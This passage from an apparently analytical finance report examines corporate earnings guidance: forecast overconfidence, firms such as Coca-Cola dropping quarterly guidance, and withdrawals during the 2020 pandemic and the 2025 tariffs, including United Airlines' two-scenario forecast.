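The managers' average stated confidence, weighted by the number of managers in each of the four groups, was about 85%. Results were inside the range about 28% of the time, above it 55% and below it 17%. Managers were far too confident if they took "within the range" literally, but their average answer was almost exactly right if they took it to mean that the company would not miss, since 83% of results were inside or above the range.

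If the managers meant literally what they said, nearly all of the gap comes from overconfidence about how narrow a range could be, and little comes from low placement alone. If the results followed a single bell curve, those three percentages would imply a range only 0.83 standard deviations wide, with its midpoint about half a standard deviation below the average result. Centring that range on the average would raise the hit rate only from 28% to 32%. To contain 85% of results, a centred range would have to be about three and a half times as wide. The calculation is rough because it treats many different companies as one and the four years include the start of the pandemic.

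Other answers in the survey suggest that some managers did not mean it literally. Although 24% said the internal projection was very likely to be above the top of the range, only 8% thought the result had less than a 50% chance of landing inside it. A manager who expects to beat the top of the range should not also think the result will probably land inside it. At least some of the 24% must have been thinking only of the lower bound or answered one of the questions carelessly.

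There is still good evidence of overconfidence. Managers who claimed to be 100% sure had missed their lower bound 12.4% of the time, so they were overconfident even if only results below the range count as misses. Managers who said 70% had the best hit rate of the four groups, which suggests that stated confidence was a poor guide to skill. Call and colleagues cite research on forecasts made more than 30 days before the quarter's end, which found that results fell above and below the range equally often. That pattern can come from ranges that are too narrow but not from ranges set too low. The University of Iowa also describes a study of 3,300 chief executives in which the overconfident ones overestimated how precisely they could predict the future.

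Hribar, Huseman and Melessa found that wider ranges had lower hit rates once they allowed for managers' implied confidence, which helps explain why width is a poor guide here. Managers seem to widen their ranges when the business is hard to predict, but not by enough to offset the added uncertainty.

Both explanations can apply to the same manager, who may set her range low because she fears a miss and make it too narrow because she underestimates how much the result could vary. Researchers could distinguish them by surveying managers on the chance that the result falls below the range and the chance that it falls above, instead of just the chance that it falls inside.

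## Coca-Cola and the firms that stopped quarterly guidance

A manager who fears missing a forecast can also stop publishing forecasts. Coca-Cola did this on 13 December 2002, when it announced that it would stop forecasting quarterly and annual earnings, and many other US companies dropped quarterly guidance in the same period. Those that explained why often said that quarterly targets encourage short-term thinking. Researchers later found that the companies that stopped had on average been performing worse than those that continued, and that they did not invest more afterwards. Most of them still forecast annual earnings, though, so they kept some checkable targets.

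### Coca-Cola's last forecast

Douglas Daft, Coca-Cola's chairman and chief executive, told a meeting of investors and analysts that the company would stop giving quarterly earnings guidance, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Coke's new guidance* (2002). The company explained in its press release that "we should not run our business based on short-term 'expectations'", as quoted by Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006) in *Is Silence Golden*. It would no longer forecast earnings per share, but it promised to keep discussing its strategy and the factors that affect its earnings, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Coke, Quarterly Estimates and the Numbers Game*.

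When Coca-Cola announced that it would stop giving earnings guidance, it also said it was comfortable with the current range of forecasts for 2003, $1.90 to $1.99 a share (Just Drinks, *Coca-Cola to stop providing earnings forecasts*, 2002). In effect, the company had issued a nine-cent range without stating a number itself. Lashinsky (2002), in *The Coke revolution*, thought this reassurance helped keep the share price steady on a day when the market fell.

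Coca-Cola also denied that its business had deteriorated. Investors may suspect that a company that stops forecasting is hiding bad news. In February 2003 the Boston Globe columnist Charles Stein, whom Chen and colleagues quote, wrote that the companies that had stopped giving guidance "all have performed poorly, not just recently but for many years". Coca-Cola itself had a reputation for meeting earnings expectations.

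AT&T and McDonald's made similar announcements soon afterwards, and Home Depot followed in February 2003. At least 13 companies in Chen and colleagues' sample said they were following common practice. Datascope, a medical device maker, said it was stopping "along with other leading companies".

Coca-Cola's influence is easy to overstate. Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide*, counted 36 companies that stopped quarterly guidance in the first quarter of 2003, up from nine in the previous quarter, and attributed the jump to Coca-Cola. But companies tend to change their guidance policy at the start of a financial year. In the same sample, 27 companies stopped in the first quarter of 2002, before Coca-Cola's announcement, and 34 in the first quarter of 2005. The second quarter of 2003 is better evidence of imitation, because 27 companies stopped then, compared with 11 in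 the second quarter of 2002 and nine in the second quarter of 2004.

### The case against quarterly targets

The argument against quarterly guidance is that managers will damage the business to meet a number they have published. Suppose a company with 100 million shares has forecast earnings of $0.50 per share for the quarter and is heading for $0.48. At a tax rate of 25%, its managers can add the missing $2 million of after-tax profit by postponing about $2.7 million of research. US accounting rules treat most research spending as an immediate expense, so the cut raises this quarter's profit, while any product lost as a result would have earned money only years later.

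The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, made this argument in 2006 when they jointly called on companies to end quarterly earnings guidance. The US Chamber of Commerce did the same in 2007 and recommended annual guidance instead. In 2018 the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, wrote that companies "frequently hold back on technology spending, hiring, and research and development" to meet quarterly forecasts. Call and colleagues cite this passage in a draft of their survey paper.

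The campaigners also argued that companies gained little from guidance. McKinsey's *The misguided practice of earnings guidance* found no evidence that frequent guidance raised a company's valuation or made its share price less volatile. The only clear effect was that trading in a company's shares increased when it began giving guidance. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, reported in *Moving Beyond Quarterly Guidance* (2021) that over 75% of surveyed investors thought companies should move away from quarterly guidance, and fewer than 7% wanted guidance for periods shorter than a year. A campaigning organisation may attract sympathetic respondents, but these answers still count against the common belief that investors insist on quarterly forecasts.

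The Chamber of Commerce knew that ending quarterly guidance had a bad name because struggling companies had done it. It therefore urged a large group of respected companies with good records to stop, so that investors would no longer see the decision as a sign of weakness. Dell was a recent example of the problem. Forbes reported in 2006 that Dell had missed its own revenue forecasts in three of the previous four quarters before it gave up quarterly guidance. Dell said it stopped because its competitors didn't provide any.

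### Which companies stopped

Houston and colleagues defined a guidance stopper as a company that had given quarterly guidance in at least three of the four preceding quarters and then gave none for four quarters in a row. They found 353 candidates in First Call's records between the start of 2002 and the first quarter of 2005. A news search showed that 94 of them were still giving guidance that the database had missed. After further exclusions, mainly of companies that had been taken over, Houston and colleagues compared the remaining 222 stoppers with 676 companies that continued giving guidance.

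| Measure, before the company stopped | Stoppers | Companies that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which earnings met or beat the consensus | 69% | 83% |
| Quarters with a loss | 28% | 18% |
| Share return over a year, relative to the market | −24% | 0% |
| Recent change of chief executive or finance chief | 20% | 9% |
| Median spread of analysts' forecasts, on a $40 share | 3.2 cents | 2.0 cents |

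The stoppers' results also worsened as the decision approached. Poor performance still predicted stopping in a regression that included these measures along with company size, litigation risk and several others. The odds of stopping were about 2.4 times as high for a company that had met the consensus in only two of the last four quarters as for one that had met it in all four. Companies were also more likely to stop if their earnings had fallen or were about to fall. Houston and colleagues used a company's later earnings to measure what its managers had expected, which assumes that managers could foresee at least some of the change.

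Besides poor performance, a recent or announced change in leadership raised the odds of stopping guidance by a factor of about 2.6. A new chief executive may sincerely dislike quarterly targets, or may just not want to inherit a predecessor's. Companies were also more likely to stop if fewer of their industry peers gave guidance and if analysts disagreed more about their earnings, which suggests the business was hard to predict.

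A company's record against its own forecasts, as opposed to the analyst consensus, did not significantly predict whether it stopped giving quarterly guidance. This is surprising if managers stop to escape targets they keep missing. According to NYU Stern's summary of the study, companies that stopped had a poorer record against both, so the result for their own forecasts may be weak because that record overlaps with the other measures of performance. Even so, the evidence links stopping more firmly to disappointing results in general than to missed guidance.

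Houston and colleagues also could not fully separate bad news from uncertainty. Their measure of the coming change in earnings had a correlation of −0.93 with their measure of how far coming earnings would depart from past earnings, because the companies with the most erratic results were mostly those whose earnings collapsed. When the regression included both measures, neither was significant. A manager who stopped guiding just before a collapse may have wanted to avoid announcing it, or may not have known how bad it would be.

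The study also offers some support for the idea that fear of lawsuits affects whether companies issue guidance more than how precise that guidance is. Companies with a higher estimated risk of a shareholder suit were more likely to stop guiding, which fits the 2021 survey, where non-guiding managers worried more about lawsuits. Chen and colleagues found the same link, but only when they replaced the values of each variable with their ranks.

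### Stated reasons and measured ones

Only 26 of the 222 firms that stopped giving quarterly guidance announced the decision publicly. These included McDonald's, Home Depot and the software company Novell, but not Coca-Cola.

| Reason given | Companies |
|---|---|
| Earnings are difficult to predict | 12 |
| Focus on the long term | 10 |
| Market or industry trend | 2 |
| Monthly sales reports will replace guidance | 1 |
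| None | 5 |

The numbers add up to 30 because four of the 26 companies gave two reasons. None cited poor performance. In Chen and colleagues' larger sample of public announcements, 28% of the companies gave no explanation, and the two most common reasons were again unpredictable earnings and a focus on the long term.

Some of these reasons were accurate. Firms that stopped giving guidance did have earnings that were harder to forecast, and they came more often from industries where guidance was less common. Their explanations were therefore more incomplete than false. A company that says its earnings are hard to predict may be right, but it may also expect them to be low and not say so.

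The long-term explanation is harder to check, since a change of philosophy rarely shows up in the accounts. One test is whether managers admit to less flattering motives in private. In the 2021 survey by Call and colleagues, managers at companies that didn't give guidance worried almost as much about falling short of it as about encouraging a short-term focus. The survey asked about worries rather than the decision to stop giving guidance, and many of these companies may never have given any. Still, the public explanations did not mention fear of falling short.

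The companies that later resumed quarterly guidance also fit the performance explanation. By October 2006, 68 of the 222 companies that had stopped (31%) had started again, after a median gap of six quarters. Houston and colleagues found some evidence that these companies had reported fewer losses and better earnings since stopping than the companies that did not resume. Managers who had stopped because they objected to quarterly targets on principle would presumably not have resumed when business improved.

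Companies that publicly renounced guidance rarely resumed it. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 96 appeared to have done so. They had excluded companies that described the stop as temporary, for example until "visibility improves", and did not follow all the companies for as long, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rate for companies that stopped without an announcement. But an announcement probably commits a company more than silence, because a company that resumes guidance has to explain why its stated objection no longer applies.

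### What investors made of the announcement

Chen and colleagues searched press releases and conference calls from October 2000 to January 2006 for companies that publicly renounced quarterly guidance. They found 72 that dropped it altogether and 24 that switched to annual guidance only. In the 2006 draft of the study, which appeared in a journal in 2011, the average share return over the three days around the announcement was −4.8%, adjusted for market movements and any earnings surprise announced at the same time.

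The −4.8% figure is strictly an estimate for at most 19 companies. Of the 73 companies in the returns sample, 54 announced the decision to stop quarterly guidance together with their quarterly earnings, and the regression has a separate term for them. The two groups' returns were both negative and did not differ significantly. An alternative method, which compared each company's announcement with its other trading days that year, gave an average of −1.2% a day. About a third of the companies had no fall.

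Investors seem to have reacted mainly to what the decision implied about future earnings. Share prices fell further at companies where analysts later made larger cuts to their next-quarter earnings forecasts. This suggests that investors took the end of guidance as a warning, and that the warning was accurate. However, some companies issued a final, usually lower, forecast in the same press release. Investors and analysts may have been responding to that forecast, and the decision to stop may have added little.

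The return was still negative after controlling for analysts' revisions, so investors may have penalized the silence itself. Chen and colleagues also considered whether investors had come to see the shares as riskier. Shares of the companies that stopped guidance did become more sensitive to the overall market, but the companies with the largest increases in sensitivity were not the ones whose prices fell most on the announcement.

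Companies that stopped guidance also lost less if they had a good record against the consensus or said they wanted to focus on the long term. Coca-Cola had a good record, gave that reason and reassured investors about the next year, and it lost almost nothing. By contrast, shares in the British-Dutch consumer goods company Unilever fell 6% on the day it abandoned guidance in 2009, during the financial crisis, according to IR Impact's *Guiding principles* (2013).

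Most companies avoided such a verdict by announcing nothing, and investors may be slow to notice a missing forecast. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* reports that companies that give no guidance later report worse earnings, and that share prices don't fully reflect this in advance. In theory, investors should assume the worst of a company that gives no guidance, which would push every manager with tolerable news to disclose it. If investors overlook the missing guidance, a manager with bad news can withhold it with little immediate effect on the share price.

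Houston and colleagues found that companies that stopped guidance without announcing it lost about 0.6 analysts relative to companies that continued, from an average of 7.5. Companies that announced the decision had no significant loss, which explains why Chen and colleagues, who studied only announcers, also found none. Perhaps analysts who might have dropped a company for poor communication saw less reason to do so when it explained its decision.

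Both studies found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and further apart after guidance ended. Houston and colleagues estimated the extra error at about 1.2 cents a quarter for a company with a $40 share price, which is small but enough to make a company miss a forecast it was expected to meet. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel found in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research* that share prices also reacted more strongly to changes in analysts' recommendations after a company stopped guiding, especially if the company was otherwise opaque.

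### More words, fewer forecasts

Campaigners hoped that companies would replace quarterly earnings forecasts with better information about strategy and the sources of future profit. Chen and colleagues found that companies disclosed more in their earnings press releases after they stopped issuing these forecasts, but Houston and colleagues found that they disclosed less about the future.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Chen and colleagues counted the words in the press release. Houston and colleagues read the disclosures of 97 firms that had stopped giving guidance and sorted each forward-looking statement into one of eight categories, such as profit margins, new products, capital spending and the expected effect of lawsuits. They excluded forecasts of earnings and sales so that ending guidance would not by itself lower the count.

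The two methods can easily give different answers. Suppose a company used to write "We expect capital spending of $40 million", and now writes "We remain committed to investing in the initiatives that will drive sustainable growth for our shareholders over the long term". The second sentence is more than twice as long, but a reader can't use it in a forecast or check it a year later. By word count, disclosure has increased, but a coder looking for statements about capital spending would record a loss.

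The two studies also differed in their sources and timing. Houston and colleagues looked at press releases, quarterly filings and conference calls, and compared the same quarter of the year before and after companies stopped giving guidance. Chen and colleagues compared press releases from the quarters just before and after the decision, so a company that moved material from its conference call into its press release would seem to disclose more, even though investors had learned nothing extra. The companies differed too, because all those in Chen and colleagues' study had announced the change, and some had promised other information instead.

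Of the 97 companies that Houston and colleagues examined, 46 made fewer forward-looking statements after they stopped giving quarterly guidance, 30 made more and 21 made the same number. The average fell by about one statement per company. A few companies did what the campaigners wanted. Hillenbrand Industries began to publish a more detailed annual outlook, and the pipeline company Kinder Morgan reported how three of its five divisions were performing against their annual budgets.

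Stopping guidance may not have caused the decline in disclosure. Houston and colleagues did not code the disclosures of companies that continued to guide, so they could not tell whether those had fallen too. Earlier research had also found that companies disclose less when their earnings decline, and many of the companies that stopped guidance had declining earnings. Their count also treats all statements within a category alike, whether or not they contain a figure. But both studies found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate, which should not have happened if companies had replaced guidance with equally useful information.

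### Did quarterly targets hold back investment?

If quarterly targets had forced managers to cut investment, companies that dropped the targets should have invested more. Houston and colleagues tracked capital and research spending for two years after companies stopped giving guidance and found no significant increase relative to companies that continued. Research spending considered separately rose by about 0.14% of total assets among the companies that stopped and did any research. This increase disappeared when they limited the influence of extreme values or adjusted for industry norms. It was also absent among the companies that had announced their decision, some of which had cited the long term as a reason.

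This is good evidence against a large and rapid benefit, but it comes mostly from troubled companies. A company whose earnings are falling may have no money to invest, whatever its guidance policy. Houston and colleagues controlled for profitability and cash flow, but their results are weak evidence of what would happen if a healthy company with plenty of cash stopped giving guidance.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005). The paper compares 309 companies that gave guidance regularly from 2001 to 2003 (in 9.7 of the 12 quarters on average) with 340 that seldom or never did. The regular guiders spent 4.8% of their total assets a year on research, and the others 6.3%. After controls for industry, size, growth prospects and other factors, the gap was 0.68% of assets, or more than a tenth of the research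 budget. Return on assets also grew more slowly at the regular guiders.

Differences between industries and companies could explain much of this. The gap was widest in healthcare, where regular guiders spent 9% of their assets on research and the others 24%. A biotechnology company with no product on sale spends heavily on research and has no profit worth forecasting each quarter, so it would widen the gap even if guidance had no effect on research spending. Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang acknowledge that managers who already focus on the short term may choose to guide more often, and that struggling companies may both cut research and warn investors about earnings.

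Their figures suggest that regular guiders had another way to meet their targets, which was to get analysts to lower their forecasts. Measured against forecasts at the start of the quarter, the regular guiders' earnings would have met or beaten the consensus 50% of the time, slightly less often than the others' (53%). By the time they reported, they met or beat it 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The difference arose because analysts lowered their forecasts during the quarter, presumably often in response to guidance. A manager who can lower the consensus this way doesn't need to cut research spending to meet it.

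The same logic may explain what Call, Chen, Miao and Tong found about accounting adjustments. Profit differs from cash received because accountants estimate items such as bad debts and unfinished sales, and managers can bias those estimates to reach a target. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (2013) matched companies that gave quarterly guidance with similar companies that did not, using data from 2001 to 2010. Unusual adjustments were about 4% smaller at the guiding companies, and about 11% smaller at those that guided every quarter. If quarterly targets pushed managers to manipulate their accounts, these adjustments should have been larger at the guiding companies.

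Later research has not settled the matter. García Osma and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management*, point out that a 2014 study by Hu and colleagues found smaller accounting adjustments at companies that had stopped quarterly guidance, which supports the campaigners' case. They attribute part of the conflict to narrow measures, because a manager under pressure can also overproduce or offer discounts to bring sales forward, and a study of research budgets would miss both. There is also some evidence that stopping changes a company's shareholders. At companies that stopped, investors gave more weight to long-term earnings, and chief executives were less likely to be dismissed over a narrow quarterly miss, than at companies that continued.

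The short-termism argument may be right about some companies, but poor performance is a much better explanation of why companies stopped giving guidance between 2002 and 2005. It predicts which companies stopped, how investors reacted and, less certainly, which companies started again.

### From quarterly to annual targets

Most firms that stopped quarterly guidance kept making forecasts that could prove wrong. Only 31 of the 222 dropped their annual guidance as well. Some of the other 191 had none to drop, but among the 97 companies whose disclosures Houston and colleagues read, 69 gave annual guidance both before and after they stopped quarterly guidance. Only three started giving annual guidance as a replacement.

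An annual target is just as falsifiable as a quarterly one, but investors test it once a year instead of four times. If a manager has a 16% chance of missing each quarterly forecast, and the misses are independent, she has about a 50% chance of at least one miss in a year. A single annual forecast with the same 16% risk keeps her chance at 16%. A strong autumn can also offset a weak spring, and she can revise the annual forecast several times before the final result.

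This is also roughly what the campaigners asked for. The Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to switch to annual guidance, and FCLTGlobal (2017) criticized only quarterly earnings guidance. A company that moves from four targets a year to one may be escaping scrutiny or taking sensible advice, and we can't tell which from the change in guidance alone.

Surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute (NIRI), a professional body, suggest that the shift was substantial. Chen and colleagues report that the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75% in 2003 to 61% in 2005, while the share giving only annual guidance rose from 16% to 28%. These must be shares of the companies that gave guidance, since together they exceed the 71% that gave any in 2005. Call, Chen and colleagues cite a NIRI figure of 27% for 2007. First Call's records, however, show quarterly guidance still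 becoming more common in the early years, while Houston and colleagues were collecting their sample. Better collection of press releases may account for some of that rise.

Some companies still gave quarterly guidance in 2021. The survey by Call and colleagues implies that about 36% of all responding companies, including those that gave no guidance, forecast quarterly results and 68% forecast annual ones. The quarterly figure is higher than NIRI's for 2007, but it does not show a revival, because the survey counted forecasts of any measure and drew on larger companies. FCLTGlobal has since described quarterly guidance as declining in the United States and reported that less than 1% of the large companies in the Eurostoxx index provide it. Annual guidance has proved less durable in a crisis, and many companies withdrew theirs in 2020, as did some in 2025.

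In September 2025 President Trump suggested requiring US companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, as Columbia Business School's *Implications of Ending Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2025) notes. This would go further than Coca-Cola's decision, which removed a target but left quarterly results that investors could still compare with last year's or with the consensus. If a company reported only twice a year, investors could not check a forecast for a single quarter, and a manager who wanted to give guidance would have to forecast at least six months. Companies could still publish quarterly results voluntarily, as they do guidance now, but those with the worst quarters would have the most reason not to.

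## Withdrawn guidance in the 2020 pandemic and the 2025 tariff shock

A company that withdraws guidance when others don't has usually been doing badly, so it is hard to tell whether its managers are unsure of the future or hiding bad news. The 2020 pandemic and the April 2025 US tariffs made earnings harder to predict at many companies at once, for reasons outside managers' control. In 2020, managers were far more likely to withdraw a forecast than to widen it. In 2025, nearly all the large US companies that discussed their annual earnings guidance still gave a figure. United Airlines gave two forecasts, one for a stable economy and one for a recession.

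### What managers did in spring 2020

In their 2021 survey, Call and colleagues asked managers who give guidance what they had done with their existing forecasts in March, April or May 2020.

| Response | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Retracted the guidance | 44% |
| Revised it down | 23% |
| Stayed silent | 16% |
| Reaffirmed it | 15% |
| Widened the range | 6% |
| Revised it up | 5% |

The answers add up to more than 100% because a company could, for example, retract its EPS forecast and lower its sales forecast. Retraction was about seven times as common as widening. The true gap may be smaller, since a manager who both lowered and widened a range may have mentioned only the lowering. One interviewee had considered stopping guidance when many others did, but instead "simplified our guidance and made it a little wider".

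Most of the retractions did not last. By June 2021, 71% of managers said the pandemic had not changed their company's guidance policy, 12% said they now gave less guidance and 9% said they gave more. Only 8% said their company had suspended guidance temporarily, even though 44% had retracted some. Presumably many managers who withdrew one forecast and later issued another did not consider this a change of policy.

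On 8 April 2020 the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, and William Hinman, who ran its corporation finance division, urged companies to disclose as much as they practicably could about their plans. They pointed managers to the safe harbour and said they did not expect the SEC to second-guess good-faith attempts to provide forward-looking information. This assurance went somewhat beyond the safe harbour, which covers only private suits. But few managers who issued guidance were very worried about lawsuits, and the SEC could not prevent them from losing credibility if they missed their targets. The survey cannot show whether the request had any effect, because it treats the three months as one period.

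Call and colleagues also asked what might lead a company to suspend or end its guidance. Of nine possible reasons, a less predictable business environment was the only one that more managers rated "very likely" than "not at all likely". 70% said expecting poor results was "not at all likely" to make them stop. That second answer is hard to believe of the companies that stopped quarterly guidance in the early 2000s, but it fits 2020 better. *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) cites two studies which found that uncertainty, not poor performance, drove most of the pandemic withdrawals. Share prices did not fall in response.

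### Seventy companies that did not resume

If investors would not punish companies for withdrawing guidance in 2020, managers who had long wanted to stop giving quarterly guidance could do so without seeming to hide something. Call, Melessa and Volant tested this idea on 312 companies that had regularly forecast quarterly earnings before the pandemic. Of these, 132 kept forecasting through the spring and summer of 2020 and 180 suspended their forecasts. By the end of 2021, 110 of the 180 had resumed and 70 had not. Bath & Body Works, for example, resumed in the first quarter of 2021, while Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company that had forecast just as regularly, had not resumed by the end of the year.

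Companies stopped giving guidance at more than three times the rate of the previous decade. At the earlier rate, fewer than 24 of the 70 would have stopped, so the pandemic seems to have changed the decision of at least 46. The next table compares the 70 with the 110 by their pre-pandemic records and their exposure to the pandemic.

| Measure | Companies that stopped, relative to those that resumed |
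|---|---|
| Meeting or beating the analyst consensus | Less often |
| Meeting or beating their own guidance | No clear difference |
| Analysts' response to their guidance | Weaker |
| Trading in their shares around earnings announcements | Heavier |
| Estimated risk of a shareholder suit | Lower |
| Sales growth | Faster |
| Return on assets | Lower |
| Exposure to the pandemic | No clear difference |

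The companies that stopped had benefited less from guidance, since analysts paid less attention to it and the companies missed the consensus more often. Call, Melessa and Volant interpret the heavy trading as a sign that investors were fixated on quarterly results, which would give managers another reason to stop. But the 70 companies had not done clearly worse against their own forecasts, and Houston and colleagues found the same for companies that stopped between 2002 and 2005. So there is no good evidence from either period that managers stopped mainly to avoid setting targets they kept missing.

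The 2020 result on lawsuits contradicts the earlier one. Houston and colleagues found that companies at higher risk of being sued were more likely to stop giving guidance, whereas in 2020 such companies were more likely to resume it. Call, Melessa and Volant suggest that guidance protects these companies by preventing large surprises when they report results. The risk of lawsuits could plausibly discourage guidance or encourage it, and the two studies don't establish which effect is stronger.

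Later share returns are the main evidence that sound companies used the pandemic as an excuse to stop giving guidance. Shares of companies that stopped during the pandemic beat the market by an average of 15.9% from the month they stopped until six months later, while shares of companies that had stopped between 2010 and 2019 lagged it by 2.2%. Call, Melessa and Volant infer that the pandemic group were strong performers that had kept giving guidance only because they feared how the market would react if they stopped.

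Supporting that inference would require comparing the companies that stopped guidance in 2020 with the 110 that resumed it after the same crisis. The study instead compares them with companies that stopped in other years. The market index it uses gives most weight to the largest companies, so if smaller companies' shares recovered faster in late 2020, the companies that stopped and those that resumed could both have beaten the index. The companies that stopped also had a lower return on assets before the pandemic, which casts some doubt on the idea that they were strong performers.

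Some managers may not have wanted to stop issuing quarterly forecasts until they tried it. A company that skips three forecasts and hears few complaints learns that it can manage without them, and it must then decide to start again. This would also produce a large group that never resumed, even if they and the companies that resumed were equally exposed to the pandemic. Either way, the crisis made it easier to stop. However, the study counts only quarterly EPS forecasts, so some of the 70 may have kept annual targets that investors could still check.

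### What companies did after the tariffs of April 2025

The US government outlined broad new tariffs on 2 April 2025, just before companies began to report their first-quarter results. Early press reports suggested another wave of withdrawals. *More companies than 'normal' are withdrawing guidance for the quarter* (Piñon, 2025) reported the view of an analyst at the bank UBS. About 40 companies worldwide had pulled or lowered their guidance in two weeks, according to a Reuters count in Gulf Today's *UPS cuts 20000 jobs, GM delays investor call as tariffs create chaos* (2025). General Motors told investors not to rely on its earlier forecast, and Volvo Cars, Delta Air Lines, Logitech and Diageo also abandoned theirs.

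*Few S&P 500 Companies Have Withdrawn EPS Guidance For 2025* (Butters, 2025) covers the results announcements of 478 companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Of these, 259 commented on their earnings per share (EPS) guidance for the year.

| What the company did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Kept its previous guidance | 139 |
| Raised it | 64 |
| Lowered it | 37 |
| Gave guidance for the first time | 8 |
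| Gave more than one range | 3 |
| Withdrew it or declined to update it | 8 |

Only eight companies (3%) withdrew or declined to update their guidance, and six of them blamed tariff-related uncertainty. In the same season of 2020, 185 companies in the index had withdrawn or not updated their annual guidance. The categories compare the level of the new guidance with the old, so they do not show how many companies widened their ranges.

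Many companies that kept their guidance still responded to the tariffs. Equifax, a credit bureau, said it would normally have raised its forecast after a strong first quarter but was holding it because of the uncertainty. CBRE, a property services company, would have pointed investors to the top of its $5.80 to $6.10 range but also held back. Both companies made their targets easier to reach without making them vaguer, much as most managers in the 2021 survey described.

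The cost of tariffs was probably also easier to estimate than that of a pandemic. Otis, which makes lifts, estimated that the tariffs then in place would cost it 12 cents a share, and included this in a forecast of $4.00 to $4.10. Exposure also differed by industry. According to the sector table in Butters (2025), in *Earnings Insight*, 29 of the 30 utilities that gave guidance kept it unchanged and 17 of 25 information technology companies raised it, while 11 of 25 consumer staples companies lowered it. A company that withdrew guidance in 2025 was also much more conspicuous than in 2020, because so few others were withdrawing theirs. The counts cannot show how much each of these reasons mattered.

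Delta's withdrawal was temporary. In April 2025 the airline said it would give an update "later in the year as visibility improves" (Butters, 2025, *Will S&P 500 Companies Withdraw EPS Guidance for 2025?*). In January 2026 it again published a full-year outlook, in which it expected earnings to grow by 20% (Delta Air Lines, 2026).

### United's two forecasts

The airlines Delta and Frontier withdrew their forecasts, saying that travel demand had largely stalled, according to Fidelity's *United Airlines warns of profit risks if US economy falters*. A few days later, United gave forecasts for the same market even though it called the economy "impossible to predict this year with any degree of confidence" in its *Form 8-K* (2025), dated 15 April. The company thought the economy would either stay weak but stable or fall into recession, and it gave a range of adjusted EPS for each case.

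| | Stable economy | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EPS for 2025 | $11.50 to $13.50 | $7.00 to $9.00 |
| Condition | Demand stays as it was in the previous six weeks, and fuel prices follow the futures market | The US economy enters a recession |
| Revenue from April to December | No figure given | 5 percentage points lower than in the stable case |

The stable range was United's original forecast from January. Under the filing's rule for adjusting that range, each further 5 points of lost revenue would reduce earnings by about $4.50 a share if the company did nothing to offset the loss. The midpoints of the two ranges, $12.50 and $8.00, are also $4.50 apart.

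Giving a separate range for each case can make guidance more precise. Suppose a manager considers the two cases equally likely, expects EPS of $12.50 in one and $8.00 in the other, and in each case has forecast errors with a standard deviation of 80 cents. If she gives a $2 range around each forecast, the range that applies will contain the result about 79% of the time. A single range would have to run from about $7.36 to $13.14 to contain the result as often, making it nearly three times as wide. Its midpoint would be $10.25, a result she thinks very unlikely.

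United's result was close to that midpoint. In July, United Airlines (2025) replaced both April ranges with a single range of $9.00 to $11.00, and United Airlines (2026) reported adjusted EPS of $10.62 for the year. This was within the July range but between the two April ranges, $1.62 above the top of the recession range and $0.88 below the bottom of the stable range. A government shutdown in the autumn cost the company about $250 million before tax, or roughly $0.58 a share after tax. Without it, EPS would have been about $11.20, still below the stable range's minimum of $11.50.

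United was wrong to expect a result at one end or the other. A single vague range of $7.00 to $13.50 would have been right. The pair of forecasts was riskier for the company but gave investors more information about what its managers believed, so investors can now see that the belief was mistaken.

It is harder to determine whether United missed its forecast. If 2025 was not a recession year, and United's revenue grew by 3.5%, the recession range does not apply. The stable range applied only if demand and fuel prices held steady. Investors can look up fuel prices but cannot see an airline's detailed bookings. Demand could have weakened in the spring without a recession, and United had given no forecast for that case. In July it reported that growth in bookings had picked up by six points since the start of the month, so demand had not held steady.

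### What a conditional forecast needs

A conditional forecast has the form "if C happens, earnings will be between A and B". It is wrong if C happens and earnings fall outside the range, and it doesn't count for or against the manager if C doesn't happen. A manager can therefore be precise about her own business without having to predict the economy. But the forecast commits her to something only if outsiders can tell whether C happened and C had a reasonable chance of happening.

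"The economy enters a recession" is a fair condition because United could not influence it, but the filing does not define it and it is slow to check. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A forecast for 2008 would have been nearly out of date by then. A published statistic with a threshold and a date, such as unemployment above 5% in September, could be checked sooner.

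United's revenue rule came closer to a good test, because the company publishes its revenue every quarter. By that rule, EPS of $10.62 corresponds to revenue about two points below the stable case. But the filing gives no revenue forecast for the stable case, so investors cannot check whether revenue was two points short. With that forecast, they could have worked out what United expected to earn at any level of revenue, including levels between its two scenarios. Managers also influence revenue, so an airline that lost passengers to a rival through its own mistakes could point to the lower revenue and say that its forecast had allowed for it.

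Other companies attached looser conditions. Fiserv, a payments company, based its 2025 earnings range of $10.10 to $10.30 a share on the assumption that tariffs would not change and consumer spending would remain stable. Whether spending is "stable" is a matter of opinion, unlike a tariff rate, which anyone can look up. And when a government keeps changing its tariffs, a forecast that assumes no change will probably stop applying before anyone can test it.

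A forecast that excludes tariffs is even harder to test. To check a forecast of "$5.00 before tariffs", an investor has to add the cost of tariffs back to reported earnings, and often only the company can estimate that cost. Alexander May, a lawyer, reviewed the spring 2025 earnings releases of 100 S&P 500 companies and found that 20% excluded tariffs from their forecasts (*A Survey of How Public Companies Are Providing Guidance in Light of Tariffs*). Another 18% included tariffs and stated their effect separately, which lets readers make the adjustment themselves. Most of the rest included tariffs without giving a figure for their effect.

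### Why managers withdraw instead of widening

When uncertainty rises far enough, giving no guidance becomes a better choice than giving even a well-chosen range, as the width model predicts. In 2020, the penalty for giving no guidance also fell as uncertainty rose. This may explain most of the withdrawals, but a very wide range also has practical drawbacks that the model leaves out.

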